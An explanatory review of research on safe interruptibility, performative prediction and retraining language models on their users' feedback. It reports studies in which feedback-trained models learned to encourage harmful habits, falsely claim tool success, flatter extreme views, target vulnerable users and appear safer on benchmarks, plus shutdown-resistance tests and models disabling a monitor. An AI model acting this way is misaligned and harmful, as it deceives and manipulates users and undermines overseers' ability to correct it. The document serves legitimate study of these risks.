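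### Ways out

The interruption policy could provide some of the exploration. If it sent the robot across the corridor 1 per cent of the time, the robot would observe about ten crossings between tosses. But the definition has to hold for every interruption policy, and a guarantee that relied on this exploration would hold only if the operator cooperated.

Data from other agents could replace the robot's own exploration. If a second robot uses the corridor freely, the first can update its table from the second robot's records. This doesn't work if operators stop every robot there. The records can also be misleading if operators stop the first robot for a reason that affects the outcome, for example because it is too heavy for the floor.

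A model of the drift helps only if it predicts the current state of the world. The robot in the argument would not need to explore if it had a timetable of when the corridor opens. But it could know that someone tosses a coin every 1,000 visits and still lose 0.15, unless it had some other evidence of the result, such as a sensor on the corridor door.

One could also weaken the requirement. While people always stop the robot in the corridor, an outdated estimate of what crossing is worth does little harm, because the robot hardly ever acts on it there. A guarantee could allow this and require only that the robot recover within a set time after the interruptions stop. It could still include the independence condition of El Mhamdi and colleagues, under which interruptions don't alter what the robot learns from each step.

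With a constant step size of 0.1, the robot needs seven crossings to recover. If it crossed on 5 per cent of steps once it was free, this would take about 140 steps, compared with about 380,000 under constant interruption with a shrinking step size. But constant exploration also leads a robot into any trap within its reach, so this solution is suitable only where the robot can survive its mistakes or ask someone before making them.

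## Language models retrained on people they have influenced

The robots in these theorems learn after every step, but a language model in public use normally doesn't. Its developer trains it before release, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) then stay fixed until the next release. The model still adapts within a conversation, because each reply depends on the whole transcript so far. But the rule that turns a transcript into a reply doesn't change, so between releases the model follows a stationary policy.

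Websites and tools change after a language model is deployed, and users ask for different things and change how closely they check its work as they get used to it. Eventually the developer retrains the model, partly on records of people whose habits and opinions the earlier version helped shape. The model then learns in large steps, one per release, and a change that looks exogenous in the new training data may be an effect of the old model.

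### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The theory of this kind of retraining began with work on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Here, a model with parameters w produces its own distribution, D(w). Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

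w_{t+1} = the w with the lowest expected loss on D(w_t)

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce.

One of their examples, retold here with a shop and invented numbers, shows the difference. A model forecasts that a customer will buy with probability 0.5 + w. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.25w, because the shop advertises more to customers with higher forecasts. Each retraining sets w to 0.2 + 0.25 times its previous value:

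0 → 0.2 → 0.25 → 0.2625 → 0.2656 → … → 0.2667

At the stable point, the model forecasts that 76.7 per cent of customers will buy, and 76.7 per cent do. The optimal model, with w = 0.4, forecasts 90 per cent when only 80 per cent buy, yet its expected squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Its exaggerated forecasts lead to more advertising, which makes the customers easier to predict. A developer who minimises expected squared error would therefore choose the model that gives inaccurate forecasts and influences customers more.

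Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

a < c / β.

The sensitivity, a, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant c is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most aβ/c, which is below 1. In the shop, the distance shrinks to a quarter with each retraining.

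If people react too sharply, a stable point may not exist. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a traffic jam is at least one half. A forecast of a jam then prevents the jam, and a forecast of a clear road causes one, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss. Suppose a model with parameter w has loss ½w² − wy, and the outcome y is 0.75w. Retraining sets w to the latest y, so w goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and on towards 0. On the first model's data, the second model has a loss of −0.28, compared with −0.25 for the first. But releasing the second model changes the data, and its loss rises to −0.14. Each new model has a lower loss than the previous one in testing but a higher loss in use, and the loss in use approaches 0, the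 worst value any model can have here.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other if the loss is curved enough and people react only weakly to the model. This result is reassuring for a model with little influence, but less so for one that millions of people consult every day.

The theory itself assumes stationarity, meaning the map from models to data stays fixed. Releasing the same model at different times must therefore produce the same data. People may react to the current model but can't carry over habits from an earlier one.

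### When the policy changes the kernel

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to decision processes. Deploying a policy π changes the transition kernel to P_π and the reward to r_π. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the decision process it creates.

Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability p, then a earns 0.5 − 0.2p and b earns 0.5 + 0.2p, with their sensitivity constant set to 0.2. Always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. A policy that chooses a with probability 0.25 averages 0.525 per step, but a developer who retrained on the resulting data would see that b earned 0.55 and a only 0.45, and would drop a.

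Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a strong enough penalty for visiting some state-action pairs much more than others. For example, with two states, a discount of 0.9, a fixed kernel and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, their formula requires a penalty coefficient above about 6,800. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 85,000. The reward would therefore have almost no effect on the resulting policy. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

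*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of large decision processes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its previous condition as well as on the current policy. This is more realistic for people, whose habits persist from one model release to the next.

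*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that earlier work settled for stable policies that are not optimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches an optimal one. Whether an optimal policy would be safer depends on the reward. If the reward is users' current satisfaction, the optimal policy may be the one that changes what satisfies them in whatever way earns the most reward, as in the dynamic-reward MDPs of Carroll and colleagues. Repeated retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it at least doesn't credit a policy for the changes that policy will cause.

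### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

That protection can disappear without any change to the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early demonstration with very small learners. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent learns only from its immediate reward, so it should defect, and simple learners did.

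Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happen to cooperate collect more reward over time, so the selection step favours them, although no learner takes the future into account. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any investment in changing the environment, including changing users. A company that tried several versions of a model and kept the one with the most satisfied users would be selecting in a similar way.

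Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without the selection step. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, despite a discount of 0. The agent could not see its own previous action, which determined part of its reward. If it switched to defecting, most of its defections soon followed other defections and earned −0.5, so defecting no longer looked better than cooperating. Q-learning's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because part of the state is hidden. It is therefore risky to rely on a learner's short horizon when the learner can't observe the effects of its past behaviour.

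In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster, and users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more drift when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below, so better accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra drift.

To remove the unwanted behaviour, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly always worked in the small tests, but it did not work well in the recommender.

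### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a language model on user reactions such as a thumbs up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth negative ones. The researchers trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

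| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Replies after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
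| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

The behaviour also appeared when the researchers made only 2 per cent of the users in the conversations about personal problems vulnerable, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The selection of training examples may help to explain this. The positive examples were the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25 per cent, so vulnerable users could supply up to 32 per cent of them if they gave the highest ratings.

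The model learned to target vulnerable users even when they weren't labelled as vulnerable. When the only sign of vulnerability was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target users who liked red. In another variant, half the users were vulnerable and nothing in their opening messages distinguished them, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

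Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. First, they mixed in standard safety data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a stronger language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking task, the model trained with filtering no longer lied about success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

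These experiments show that a model can learn to exploit people's reactions, but they give less evidence that it can change people. The simulated users never learned from one release to the next, and conversations lasted one or two turns. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence. The advice task comes closest to endogenous change, because the model's words affect what the user does, which affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

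The setup is also artificial because the booking tool always failed and risky choices always turned out well. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers. The tasks in that study were less serious, and the evaluators were not the model's own users.

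More recent work shows why developers want to train on user interactions anyway. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updated an 8-billion-parameter model over 1,500 interactions, adding a new preference every 500. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. But the three preferences were compatible, so the simulated user never changed her mind. The paper also measured success by how often the updated model's replies beat an older version's on a given preference, which wouldn't show whether the model had created that preference.

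### Preference data that goes out of date

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely, without building a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and that these rewards never change. If people's views shift while the data are being collected, DPO treats the disagreement between their old and new judgments as noise.

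*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) gives each comparison a date and lets the reward depend on time. Its method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss from each comparison by a factor that shrinks as the comparison ages. With a factor of 0.95 per time step, a comparison 50 steps older than the newest has about 8 per cent of the newest one's weight.

Their theorem bounds how much worse the trained model is than the best one for present preferences. The bound is proportional to

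d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms. B is a variation budget for the preference parameters, d is their number and n is the number of comparisons. The developer has to know B, every time step needs a minimum amount of data, and the data have to cover the kinds of answers that matter. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows along with n and the bound no longer shrinks, as happened with the dynamic-regret bounds for changing worlds.

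Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on simulated drift, for example by gradually shifting opinions on global issues from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. It predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary methods. After sudden changes close to the present, the gap reached 20 percentage points in some tests. When preferences did not change, it did as well as ordinary methods. Adding the date to the prompt and training as usual hardly helped.

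The method discounts old data to handle drift that comes from outside, such as new information or cultural trends. If an earlier release caused the drift, discounting gives more weight to the preferences that release influenced. Suppose a model changed its users' views during the last 20 of 100 time steps. With equal weights, the answers it influenced make up 20 per cent of the training signal. With a discount factor of 0.95, they make up about 65 per cent, so the next release follows the influenced preferences much more closely. Someone who thinks the influence was illegitimate would want to give the older answers more weight, but they couldn't tell from the dates or the answers what caused the change.

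Even a model that fits people's preferences perfectly at release goes out of date as those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those ways of thinking after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Several newer methods adapt after release instead. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has the agent keep a separate record of a user's preferences and revise it when she makes a correction. Its model lets preferences change at any time but does not distinguish changes that the agent caused. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the time a person takes to choose between two answers, which gives information about the strength of her preference.

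Adaptation still takes time. *PREFER* (2026) tested two versions of a system that summarises product reviews. The simulated user's interest moved gradually from one topic to another, and both versions lagged behind her. The version that picked its evidence partly at random recovered better, while the other tended to stay with its early choices. This is the familiar exploration problem, since a system that shows only what a user used to like gets little evidence that her tastes have changed.

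### Shutdown tests and tabular theorems

Researchers have also begun to test whether language models accept being switched off. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test for fine-tuned models, with prompts that announce a permanent shutdown or press the model to confirm that it has no objection. A judge gives each reply one of four labels according to how strongly it resists. The judge ignores tone, so a polite reply that tries to delay the shutdown counts as resistance, while a sentimental reply that accepts it does not. Replies are weaker evidence than actions, but some evidence comes from actions too, such as models disabling the monitor in Hudson's programming experiment.

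The premises of the theorem about interrupting Q-learning don't hold for these models, so none of this refutes the theorem. The models have no table with an entry for every state and action, they don't try every action in every state infinitely often, and their weights don't change during the test. Nobody has proved the corresponding result for the policy-gradient methods that developers often use to train them. In these tests, shutdown appears as text in the prompt, and the model's reaction depends on what it learned from human writing and later training, not on a history of interruptions.

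A model that passes every shutdown test may still not be safely interruptible, because the definition concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and a language model learns from them mainly at the next retraining. Suppose users stop an agent more often when it announces a risky step, and then rate the unfinished task badly. A developer who trains on those ratings will teach the next version to announce risky steps less often, even if both versions agree to shut down whenever anyone asks. To detect this, the developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how they behave when nobody interrupts either. This would test the property the theorem describes, but only for one round of retraining and the developer's users at that time.
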